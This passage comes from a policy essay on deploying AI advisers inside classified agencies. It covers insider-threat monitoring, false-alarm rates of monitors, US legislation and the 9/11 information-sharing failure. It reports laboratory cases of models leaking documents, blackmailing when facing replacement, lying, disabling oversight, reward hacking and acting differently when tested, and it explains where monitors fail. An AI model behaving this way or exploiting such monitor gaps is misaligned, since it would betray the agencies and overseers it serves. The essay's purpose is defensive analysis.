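Agencies can also now address the complaint that nobody can disprove a mosaic claim. An official could name the secret at risk, give a model the supposedly dangerous documents, and see whether it finds the secret. Removing one document at a time would then show which pieces matter, much as Wen and Li used records of successful attacks to choose which passages to cut. Starting from a short list of secrets, such as the identities of officers under cover, also avoids judging 166 million triples.

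If a model succeeds, that is good evidence that the combination is dangerous, as long as the model didn't already have the answer. A failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because a better model might succeed a few months later. In Wen and Li's sample, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, used web search to identify 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Agencies would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models. They should also erase the copy that ran each test, since it was given all the pieces and may have worked out the secret.

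## Insider-threat monitoring applied to AI

An AI adviser that works out a secret from permitted files breaks no access rule, and neither does an analyst who reads an assigned report and later sells its contents. Agencies try to catch such analysts by monitoring how they use their access, and much of that monitoring could work on an AI.

### The program for people

Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011 after Manning's leaks, made the head of every agency that uses classified networks responsible for an insider-threat program. It also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop common standards, and the resulting minimum standards came out in November 2012. The definition that Pistillo and colleagues quote describes an insider threat as the risk that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly",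 to harm national security. This definition covers carelessness, so an agency can apply it to an AI without deciding whether the model intends anything.

The main purpose of the 2012 standards is to bring scattered records together. Each agency must have a team that can obtain security, counterintelligence, network and personnel files, so that an analyst can see when someone copying unusual documents also has a new disciplinary record. Nobody at the FBI could have made such a connection about Hanssen, because his breaches were never entered in his file. Employees must also take awareness training soon after getting access and every year after that.

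The standards require user activity monitoring on all classified networks. A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those networks, requires software that can record keystrokes, capture screens, copy the contents of emails and chats, and follow a file after someone renames or moves it. Each record must identify a particular user. The software flags activity that matches set triggers, such as a large transfer to a removable drive, and a human analyst decides how to respond.

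Agencies also judge whether a person may hold a clearance. Since June 2017 they have used 13 adjudicative guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent a problem is, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

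Agencies used to reinvestigate people with a Top Secret clearance about every five years, and people with a Secret clearance every ten. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, automated checks of criminal, financial, terrorism and public records run for as long as someone holds a clearance. This continuous vetting lets the security office learn of an arrest soon after it happens instead of years later.

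### Which signals carry over

Only two of the 13 guidelines, on protected information and the use of computers, apply to a model almost unchanged. The first already treats trying to see material outside one's need-to-know as a warning. Most of the rest require a human life, though some have a rough equivalent in the model's supplier or its instructions:

| Signal in a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI |
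|---|---|
| Debt or sudden wealth | The supplier's commercial interests |
| Foreign travel and contacts | The origin of the model, its training data and its updates |
| A grievance | Instructions that conflict with what the agency now wants |
| Drinking or drug use | None |
| Opening too many files | The same, compared with similar tasks |
| Working at odd hours | Activity before anyone asked for it or after the task ended |
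| Opening irrelevant files | Files that don't bear on the user's request |
| Trying to get past permissions | The same |

Relevance is probably the most useful of these signals, and it is easier to judge with an AI than with a person. When Manning opened cables about Iceland, no record showed what question she was trying to answer. An adviser's log can list the user's request alongside every file the adviser opened to answer it. If the Iraq analyst asks about militia commanders and the adviser opens the personnel file of the analyst's supervisor, a monitor can spot the mismatch from that one session.

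Monitoring AI agents requires new baselines for volume and timing. A person who opens 500 reports in an hour is almost certainly copying them, but an agent may open that many whenever someone asks for a thorough search. Activity at three in the morning also means little if the agent has an overnight task.

An AI adviser's closest equivalent to an employee's grievance is a conflict between its instructions and its agency's policy. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, models leaked documents when a company's new direction conflicted with the goal in their instructions. An agency can find and correct such conflicts by reading an adviser's instructions whenever policy changes, whereas a security officer has to guess what an employee resents. This check doesn't cover goals that a model picked up in training.

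Monitoring also has to establish who did what. If an agent works through an analyst's account, ordinary software records the agent's actions as the analyst's. The analyst may come under suspicion for searches the agent chose, and a pattern in the agent's behaviour across many users will look like unrelated odd behaviour by different people. Giving each agent its own identity, linked to the official it is working for, solves both problems.

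### The case for calling AI an insider

In their June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that agencies should treat AI models as insider risks. They reduce the official definitions to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security. AI models already have authorized access, and they have taken such actions in laboratory tests.

The memorandum matches behaviour seen in those tests to the government's categories. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders would be leaking if the material were classified. One that tampers with a task could be committing sabotage, and one that copies out its own weights could be stealing government property. A model could also cause a "spill", the official term for an accidental disclosure. Models in tests have also accessed restricted tools without permission, lied about what they did and tried to disable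 oversight, any of which would make an insider harder to catch.

Existing insider-threat rules mostly leave out AI models. Pistillo and colleagues note that section 951 of the 2017 defense act and a Defense Department instruction on insider threats refer to "a person", while the rules for contractors define an insider as "personnel". Rewriting these definitions would be simple. Deciding what an insider-threat program should do once it covers a model would be harder, since a model has no credit record to check.

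The recommendations begin with adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke misconduct in conditions that resemble the model's actual job. Agencies should then monitor models continuously during use, and promptly block and report harmful attempts. They should also add controls that prevent damage even if a model passes the tests, evades monitoring and tries to cause harm. A full program would define which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and set procedures for containing the model, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case.

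The memorandum suggests that AI may now be a greater risk than human staff, because programs to catch human insiders are already running. This is possible, but it depends on those programs working well. The memorandum says the government has "successfully" addressed human insiders, yet Teixeira leaked for more than a year when the insider-threat program was over a decade old, and colleagues who noticed him kept quiet. AI systems are also subject to the ordinary security rules for software, so they aren't entirely uncontrolled.

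### Insider or software?

The memorandum's central claim is that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. The opposing view is that an AI is software, and that agencies should control it through least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each program only the permissions its task requires. On this view, an agency needs to prevent a model from opening a file on China or sending an email when its task doesn't require it, but doesn't need to determine whether the model is loyal.

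The claim is right about the damage, because an Iraq report that reaches a journalist does the same harm whether the analyst or the analyst's AI agent sent it. Investigators would also start with the same questions about who had access, what left the network and when.

Insider-threat monitoring is much weaker as a guide to prevention. An agency can restrict and test a model in ways it can't with an employee, and it can delete the model. Employees also have rights that shape the human program. Executive Order 13587 forbids agencies to use the program against lawful whistleblowing, for example to an inspector general. Models have no such protection, and the memorandum counts whistleblowing by an AI among the misconduct to prevent.

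The memorandum's claim also broadens between its summary, which compares the risks, and its conclusion, which states that AI models themselves "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". The evidence doesn't support the broader claim, which could mislead officials. An agency that thinks of a tested model as a cleared colleague may start trusting it to leave secrets out of a memo, as it trusts cleared people to do.

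Least privilege limits what a program can reach. That works well for a database, but an agent also chooses what to do with its permissions. An AI adviser that has to read and rank intercepts can hide an important one by ranking it low, without exceeding its permissions. For the same reason, agencies monitor people as well as restricting their access.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much harm a model can do with the permissions its useful work requires. An adviser that answers one question from five documents can usually do little, so treating it as software is nearly enough. An agent that works overnight across a department's email could do a great deal. Agencies should start with least privilege and monitor how the model uses the permissions it still has. The memorandum's call for controls that hold against a hostile model seems largely consistent with this approach.

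### What is easier with an AI

An operator can log everything a model reads and writes. User activity monitoring can't capture this much about people, who can memorize a document, as Montes did, or discuss it over dinner. Investigators can also replay a model's suspicious session, which they could not do with a human spy such as Hanssen. They can give a fresh copy of the model the same context and see whether it repeats the behaviour, then remove one document or instruction and see whether the behaviour stops.

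Even a complete log doesn't show why a model acted. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out what influenced them. If an AI adviser ranks an intercept low, the log will show the ranking and perhaps a plausible reason, but a reviewer would have to read the intercepts to know whether the ranking was fair.

Agencies can repeat tests as often as they can afford to. The number matters because serious misconduct may be rare. If the chance of misconduct in each test is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is

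(1 − p)ⁿ.

After 1,000 tests with no harmful behavior, an agency can be about 95% confident that an AI adviser behaves harmfully in fewer than 0.3% of sessions, or 3,000 in a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below ten in a million, the agency would need about 300,000 such tests. It could feasibly run that many on an AI, but not on a person. The figure assumes that the tests resemble the real work.

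Revoking a model's access is also faster than revoking an employee's. An operator can end a session and cancel its credentials within seconds, without the legal, pension or personal complications of removing a person. Laatsch expected to notice if colleagues changed his permissions, but a copy of a model can't react once it has stopped running. Removing a model from the whole department takes longer; the Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude.

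### What is harder

Copies of the same model tend to fail together. Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal. It should expect about one disloyal analyst, with a 63% chance of at least one and a negligible chance of ten or more. If 1,000 copies of one model replace the analysts, and the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden loyalty, the expected number is still one. But there is a 99.9% chance that none are disloyal and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are.

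Monitoring software often detects insider threats by comparing a user with colleagues in similar jobs, or with the user's own past. If every copy of an AI adviser has had the same flaw since its first day, neither comparison will show anything unusual. A monitor needs an outside standard, such as a different developer's model doing the same task or a person's judgment of which files the task required. However, once investigators find the flaw in one copy, they know that the others have it too.

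Deterrence mostly disappears when the insider is an AI model. People who handle secrets know that agencies monitor them and that leaking can mean decades in prison. No one has shown that punishment deters a model in the same way, and the prospect of replacement was one of the triggers for blackmail in the 2025 experiment. The officials, engineers and companies behind a model can still go to prison or lose contracts, which is a good reason to record who gave an agent its instructions.

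A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but it scored lower when researchers suppressed its internal sense of being tested. An agency can reduce the difference by building tests from its own past tasks and by comparing test logs with logs of real work. If a model opens far more irrelevant files in use than in testing, the test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

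Agents that behave well alone may not behave well in groups. Individual models sometimes reward hack, meaning they exploit a flaw in a task's scoring to get credit without doing the task properly. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted might copy it, and might then cheat on new tasks too.

It is unclear whether behavior as serious as leaking a secret could spread in the same way. If it could, an agency that tested agents one at a time and added up the results would miss it.

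Blocking one agent's misconduct may not be enough if the attempt stays visible in a workspace that other agents read, because they may copy it. Compartments could help by keeping the attempt out of other agents' view, although they weren't designed for this purpose. Monitors should also look for clusters of small violations among agents that work together.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose that an agency's advisers run a million sessions in a month and that ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the monitor is probably better than agencies should expect. It would still produce

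10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms, and
999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's alarms would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to investigate, a month's alarms would take about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work for one person. Investigators who have dismissed the first 200 may check the next one less carefully. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week of September. Even at one session per user, the monitor would raise about 2,000 false alarms a week.

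Catching more of the harmful sessions hardly changes this, while raising fewer false alarms changes it a lot:

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Two monitors like the first, both of which must flag a session | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |

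The last row holds only if the two monitors make independent mistakes. Two copies of the same model would tend to flag the same harmless sessions, so the second would remove few of the false alarms. A real pair would fall between these two cases, and an agency could find out where by running both monitors on sessions that people have already checked.

False alarms do less damage with an AI than with a person. Pausing an adviser's session by mistake delays the user by a few minutes. An unwarranted investigation can ruin an employee's career, which is partly why Teixeira's colleagues were afraid to report him. An agency could therefore let software pause all 1,000 or so flagged sessions and save its investigators for those that involve human sources, repeated alarms or attempts to send something out. Automatic pauses would be riskier during a military operation, when a few minutes may matter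 a great deal.

Harmful AI sessions may not occur at a steady low rate, as the assumption of ten implies. Such a rate is a reasonable guess for human spies, who mostly turn up one at a time, but a flaw shared by every copy of a model could produce no harmful sessions for months, then 100,000 after an update or a change of policy. A sudden rise in alarms may therefore be more informative than any single alarm, and agencies should watch the total after every change to the model.

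### What American law requires

The enacted defense act for fiscal year 2026 deals mainly with protecting AI from attackers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 6601 directs the director of the National Security Agency to develop security guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain. It could make a model harder to steal or tamper with, but it does not limit which secrets a model may read.

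Other sections come closer. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI systems in the Defense Department, covering risks such as poisoned training data and unauthorized access. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing models, and section 6603 calls for testing standards on qualities that include "lawfulness, and trustworthiness" for common uses of AI in intelligence. Together these could develop into something like vetting, but as the Congressional Research Service describes them, none extends the insider-threat program to AI.

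Section 703 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would give the Director of National Intelligence a year to review whether the intelligence agencies' identity and access systems are adequate for AI agents. The review would have to evaluate how well agents can identify themselves as non-human, how to delegate "clearance entitlements" to them, and whether agencies can trace each action to the cleared person the agent is working for.

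These provisions follow the software view more than the insider view. An agent would be given part of a person's access, much like the delegated clearance that compartmented-access rules suggest, and a human would remain accountable for the agent. Until the review is complete, the Director could not let outside departments use intelligence agencies' information in their agents. That could keep intelligence out of many of the Pentagon's agents for up to a year.

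The Director would then have to issue guidance on how agents may operate and what they may access. The bill lists measures for this guidance, including logs of every action and the inputs behind it, ways to reverse unauthorized actions, continuous monitoring, and documentation of every other system an agent can reach. But the Director only has to "consider" these measures, so the final guidance could leave many of them out.

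Section 703 defines an agent as a system that decides on actions and can carry them out directly on computer systems, data or outside services. It excludes any system that "solely generates informational or advisory output for a human operator to act upon". A system that only gives advice would therefore not be subject to the access review, even if it read the most sensitive files in the government. An adviser that chooses its own searches is a less clear case, since a search is arguably an action on data, but the exclusion seems to cover it as long as its only product is advice.

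There are practical reasons to exclude chat assistants from review, since agents can delete files and send messages, and reviewing every chat assistant would be an enormous task. But an adviser can slant a ranking or persuade an official to pass something on. The simulated Claude that coached a junior researcher shows how a system can use advice to do what it would otherwise need an email account to do. It might be better to choose which systems to review by what they can read as well as what they can do, so that an adviser with access to several compartments would get the same review as an agent.

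Other parts of the bill do apply to advisers. Agencies would have to track security incidents involving any AI system and label AI outputs that help produce intelligence for lethal targeting. The Director would also have to review how agencies use AI in targeting and report on it to Congress. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer would be responsible for the incident tracking, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) noted in July that no statute establishes the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it.

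S. 4615 is still far from becoming law. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 on 20 May to send the bill to the full Senate, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The report, dated 5 August, is the latest confirmed step, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. Federal News Network describes provisions in the House version that would create a chief AI officer by law and "significantly" increase funding for frontier models, but it mentions nothing like section 703.

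Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defense act, which has met unusual resistance this year. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version because of the war in Iran, and President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voting bill. S. 4615 will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce section 703.

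## What restriction costs in useful advice and in oversight

An AI adviser can't base its advice on files it can't open. Similar limits on people have already harmed the work of government agencies. The best-documented case is the American failure to find Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two al Qaeda members who helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001.

### Two names in separate files

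In late 1999 the NSA studied communications involving a "Khalid" and a "Nawaf" and suspected they belonged to "an operational cadre". According to the 9/11 Commission, a search of the NSA's own database would have quickly turned up Nawaf's probable full name. But the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and nobody requested that search.

The CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, learned that he had an American visa, and lost him in Bangkok. It didn't tell the FBI about the visa or put him on a watchlist. He and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on 15 January. In March the CIA received a cable about Hazmi's flight, which several people there opened but nobody acted on.

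*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes how a source identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur in January 2001. The man was Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the warship USS Cole three months earlier. The FBI was investigating that bombing, but the CIA didn't tell it that Khallad had met Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the 9/11 hijackers.

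On 15 May a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables, including those about the visa and the flight. He was thinking about Malaysia and didn't mention the American connection to his FBI colleagues. On 11 June an FBI analyst showed three of the photographs to the Cole investigators in New York, who asked why anyone had followed these men. She had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and the flight but said nothing. He later explained that he wasn't authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

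Mihdhar received a new visa two days after that meeting and flew to New York on 4 July. Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, began rereading the cables on 24 July, in her free time. She found the one about Hazmi's flight on 21 August and immediately saw why it mattered. The next day immigration officials confirmed that Mihdhar had returned.

The FBI's request to find Mihdhar went to New York on 28 August, marked "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. It went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An analyst kept the experienced Cole investigators out because she believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal work required it. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood those rules.

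Better sharing might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would have been enough, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when its members failed to enter the country. It thought that detaining them could have derailed the plot, but that finding them in late August would have taken luck as well as skill.

### The same case with AI advisers

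Suppose each agency had had a current AI adviser that could search only that agency's files:

| Agency | What its adviser could have told a user | What it could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Nawaf's probable surname and his friendship with Khalid | That both men had American visas |
| CIA | By March 2000, Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight; by January 2001, Mihdhar's link to Khallad | That Mihdhar returned on 4 July 2001 |
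| State Department | That both men got visas in Jeddah at almost the same time | That either was a suspect |
| Immigration service | Both men's arrivals, and no record of Hazmi leaving | That either was a suspect |
| FBI | What earlier cases had uncovered about the suspected facility | Mihdhar's link to that facility |

The CIA's adviser would have been very useful even with this restriction. The analyst on loan needed four weeks of spare time to find facts that a current model could extract from the cables in minutes. Compartments explain only part of the failure, because people at the CIA had the cables but lacked the time, or a reason, to connect them. Someone would still have had to ask the adviser the right question and then pass the answer to the FBI.

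The New York investigators, by contrast, asked the right questions, but an adviser with only FBI files would have answered them badly. "No record of a US visa" would have accurately described those files, but an investigator might have taken it to mean that Mihdhar had no visa.

Automated checks can also give people more access where staff assume the rules are stricter than they are. The NSA had approved passing its information to the Cole investigator who wanted to join the search in August, but the analyst told him to destroy his copy of the request. A program with an up-to-date record of the NSA's approval would have given him the reports.

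An adviser with every agency's files could have connected the two men to the United States in early 2000, but it would also have turned up many other suspicious travellers. The Commission sympathized with officers "drowning in information", and the case seems much clearer now that we know which two names to look for.

### The duty to share

Lee Hamilton, vice chairman of the 9/11 Commission, said that "'need to share' must replace 'need to know,'" as quoted in Nextgov's *9-11 Commission stresses info sharing* (2004). The Commission's *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information* gives two main reasons. Need-to-know assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials also risk punishment for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little.

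In January 2009 the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, signed Intelligence Community Directive 501. It made agencies "stewards" of their information and required them to provide it to other agencies, according to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009). Senior officials could exempt material if sharing it might compromise sources, methods or activities. The directive also required intelligence staff to look for relevant information held elsewhere and request it.

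The directive distinguishes discovery (learning that a report exists) from retrieval (reading it). *Improving Protection While Expanding Access*, a government account of the reform, describes a central library of more than three million intelligence products. Analysts could run one search there instead of visiting over 50 websites.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, published in June 2011, found that information sharing had mixed results. Sharing contributed to the arrest of Najibullah Zazi before he could bomb the New York subway in 2009. But in December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, although his father had warned American embassy officers about him. Some FBI analysts couldn't open all the relevant reports. Other analysts had trouble connecting reports because they had to search several databases on top of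 their daily work. An AI adviser could considerably help the analysts who had to search several databases, but it could help the FBI analysts only if somebody widened its access.

Chelsea Manning's leaks pushed agencies back towards restricting information, but the duty to share it remained. An agency deploying an AI adviser therefore has to respect both the need-to-know rule and the duty to share. Blocking every file that the adviser might not need would satisfy only the need-to-know rule.

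### How much worse the advice gets

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told German the problem is "kind of a Catch-22" because an AI that gets enough information knows too much, and one that gets too little "can't do its job".

Some of the access-control experiments measured part of this loss. Models were much worse at completing restricted pages without the right adapter. The defence that best protected tables held by separate agents also made Gemini 2.5 Pro fail harmless tasks more often. These tests used websites and invented records, so they are weak evidence of how much an intelligence analyst would lose.

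The loss should be greatest for questions that combine many facts. Suppose the adviser can open 90% of the relevant documents, and a correct answer requires k of them. If access to each is independent, the chance that the adviser has them all is

0.9ᵏ.

That is 90% for one document, 59% for five and 35% for ten. Real restrictions are less evenly spread, because a compartment's documents are all open or all closed to the adviser. The adviser might see every document it needs for most questions about Iraq, but none of the important ones for a question about Chinese weapons there.

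A missing document does more harm if the user doesn't know it is missing. But telling the analyst that the adviser has withheld a China report would reveal that the report exists. It is safer to end every answer with the same list of collections the adviser searched. The analyst can then see that the answer covers only Iraq files, but can't tell from the list whether the adviser withheld a report on that particular question.

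An agency could also measure how much useful advice it loses to restriction. It could give the adviser 200 old questions whose answers are now known, once with its normal access and once with every relevant file. Graders cleared for all the material would compare the answers without knowing which were which. This would be expensive, because few people have such clearances and the copy of the adviser with full access would need strong protection. But the results would show which compartments cause the greatest loss, and the agency could reconsider those first.

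### Duplicate systems and public chatbots

Separate advisers cost more to run. If ten compartments each have their own copy of a model, document store and logs, the agency has ten systems to approve, update and test. It also needs enough computing power for each one's busiest hour, even if the others are idle. Someone cleared for several compartments then has to combine the advisers' answers. Such people are scarce, and their time may become the main limit on how fast the agency works.

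Officials who find the approved tools too slow or too limited may turn to public ones. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Gottumukkala was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The uploads set off security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security reviewed whether they had exposed government information.

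CISA said Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use, which weakens this case as evidence of rule-breaking. In a letter of 5 February, Senator Grassley (2026) asked him whether the report was accurate, why he had sought permission, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. The episode still shows the limits of detection, since an alert after an upload can't bring the document back.

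A secure network makes uploading harder, but an official can still describe a classified problem to a chatbot on a personal phone, where no agency system would record the conversation. An adviser with somewhat broader access and good logs may therefore be safer than a tightly restricted one that people avoid. The agency should at least compare the two before it tightens a rule, and it can check afterwards whether use of the approved adviser has fallen.

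### The Pentagon's push for data

The Pentagon has decided that it restricts data too much. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 contains "aggressive data-access mandates", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy orders the department's AI office to get past "bureaucratic blockers" that have slowed data sharing and software certification.

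A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said it could take problems to the deputy secretary, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

It is unclear how far this power extends to need-to-know. The basic rule comes from an executive order, not a statute, but a department ordinarily can't waive an order from the president. Many of the detailed rules on certifying systems and connecting databases are the department's own, and the board could presumably waive those. Waiving security requirements for new AI systems seems risky unless someone first checks what each requirement prevents, since the CIA lost the Vault 7 tools from a network that lacked user activity monitoring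 and effective controls on removable drives.

The strategy has a reasonable aim, given what happened in 2001, but it calls for measuring "cycle time and adoption rates", which rewards fast deployment and heavy use. The Commission wanted incentives for sharing and an audit trail showing who read what. If the department also counted how often AI advisers opened files irrelevant to a user's question, officials would have a reason to care about both sharing files and tracking who reads them.

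### Who can inspect a compartmented adviser

Restriction can also make it harder for the people who check the adviser's work to notice repeated mistakes. Suppose the same model serves ten special access programs and, once in each, ranks an important intercept too low. Each program's manager sees one odd result. An inspector who could compare all ten would suspect the model, but there may be no inspector with access to every program.

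Misuse is even harder to find. If an official has an AI adviser draw up an illegal list of people to watch, the log may record every step, but only people admitted to the compartment can read it, and the official may help decide who is admitted. Courts can't review the list if the government never discloses it, and legislators can't ask about a program they don't know exists.

Agencies had problems with withheld information before AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers think agencies tend to withhold information that might give them leverage in decisions. A senior officer told the 9/11 Commission that before the 2001 attacks, military plans and intelligence about al Qaeda arrived in a red ziplock package, and many generals and admirals never had the clearances to see inside. Those generals and admirals couldn't point out the plans' weaknesses.

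Forethought describes a more extreme version of the danger, in which AI surpasses the best human experts at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. Only a few organizations can build it, and a few people run each one. Those people could demand exclusive access "on security or productivity grounds", then use the AI to gain power over rivals who have nothing comparable. They would need far fewer human helpers than past coup plotters did, so fewer people could refuse to take part or warn others.

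Forethought's April 2025 argument about coups concerns access to a powerful AI, whereas compartments mainly control access to information. But if an agency puts its best adviser inside a compartment, whoever controls admission to the compartment also decides who can use and examine the adviser. A rule meant to limit an AI's leverage over officials would then give one official more leverage over the rest. Forethought wrote that this risk depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. Models have improved greatly since, which makes the question more urgent, though a coup would require much more than a good adviser.

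Forethought recommends protecting models against theft and tampering by anyone, including the company's own senior executives. It also recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems and building technical expertise in both the executive branch and the legislature. A government can follow all of this advice by limiting secrets to the people who need them, including inspectors.

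The obvious reply to the oversight objection is therefore to give overseers clearances. American intelligence agencies provide a precedent. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), each agency has a board of senior staff who settle disputes over sharing information. Security officers must clear the members for all information, and members should get access to a new controlled program within 15 business days of its creation.

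These boards would be poor overseers of a disloyal official, because the members work for the agencies whose disputes they settle. The Director can also restrict what a member sees. An agency head who requests a restriction must give a "compelling justification", and the Director's staff review all restrictions every year. These rules make abuse harder but leave the decision inside the executive branch.

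Inspectors for AI advisers would need more independence. Their access should come automatically with the job, and the head of a program shouldn't be able to revoke it during an investigation. They would also need the adviser's complete logs and a copy of the model to test, since the program's managers could leave things out of a briefing. Congress's intelligence committees already oversee many secret programs, but they would need technical staff who can examine a model.

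An inspector may want an AI to read the logs, but an AI that reads every compartment's logs would have more access than any adviser it inspects. The agency could limit that danger by starting a fresh copy of a model, preferably another developer's, for each investigation and erasing its context afterward. The investigators could keep their findings and the evidence for them under the appropriate label.

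### Ways to share part of a secret

An agency doesn't have to choose between opening a compartment to an adviser and closing it completely. It can give access for one task, supply summaries without sources, or have a person approve each transfer:

| Approach | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access for one task | The user knows which files might matter | Doesn't help if nobody thinks to ask |
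| Summaries without sources | The fact matters more than its origin | Readers can't judge how reliable it is |
| Human approval of each transfer | Transfers are few and mistakes very harmful | Slow, and busy approvers stop reading |

Access limited to one task would have suited the New York meeting. The FBI analyst could have asked an adviser whether anyone in the photographs had a connection to the United States, with temporary access to CIA cables, visa files and immigration records granted for that question. Such access wouldn't have helped the NSA in 1999, because no one there was trying to find out who Nawaf was.

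The 9/11 Commission proposed the second approach. Officials would separate the facts from the sources and methods when they first wrote a report, then circulate the most shareable version that was still meaningful. Readers who needed more could ask for it, leaving a record of the request. In March 2000 the CIA could have sent the FBI two sentences: "Two men with suspected al Qaeda links have American visas. One flew to Los Angeles on 15 January." The FBI could have started looking for the men without learning how the CIA knew about them.

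However, removing the source can mislead an AI adviser. If three summaries come from one informant, the adviser may treat them as three independent confirmations. The agency could give each source a code number so that the adviser recognizes repeats, but a reader could then collect everything one source had said and perhaps work out who it was. A better solution may be for the summary writers to merge summaries from the same source before release.

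The ODNI rules show how human approval works in practice. An analyst who discovers a relevant report writes to its steward, explaining the analyst's role and mission. The steward must accept this as proof of need-to-know unless specific information contradicts it. Refusing a request because of risk requires "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk significantly outweighs the need. The review boards can also agree on a partial or sanitized version.

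If both sides contest a request to the end, the deadlines add up to 40 business days before it reaches the Director, who has no deadline. If the CIA analyst had needed this process when she found Hazmi's flight on 21 August 2001, it could have lasted until mid-October. The rules allow faster review when lives are at risk, but the FBI marked its own request that month as routine.

An AI adviser would overwhelm such a process. If it requested 1,000 transfers a day and a person spent two minutes on each, each day's reviews would take 33 hours, or the full-time work of at least four people. The presumption in favour of the requester would also be dangerous, because an adviser could write a plausible justification for every file. Officials should therefore make the requests themselves, with each request covering a task instead of a single file, and keep individual approval for material such as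 the names of human sources.

Agencies could find connections nobody has thought to look for, with less disclosure, by separating discovery (learning that a relevant file exists) from retrieval (reading it). A matching program could compare names across agencies and alert one cleared officer in each that the other has something relevant, without showing either the file. By March 2000 it could have matched Hazmi's name in a CIA cable, a visa record and an immigration record. The program wouldn't have to give advice, so it would have little opportunity to slant anything. It would need to handle different spellings of Arabic names, and agencies would still have to exempt files whose existence is secret.
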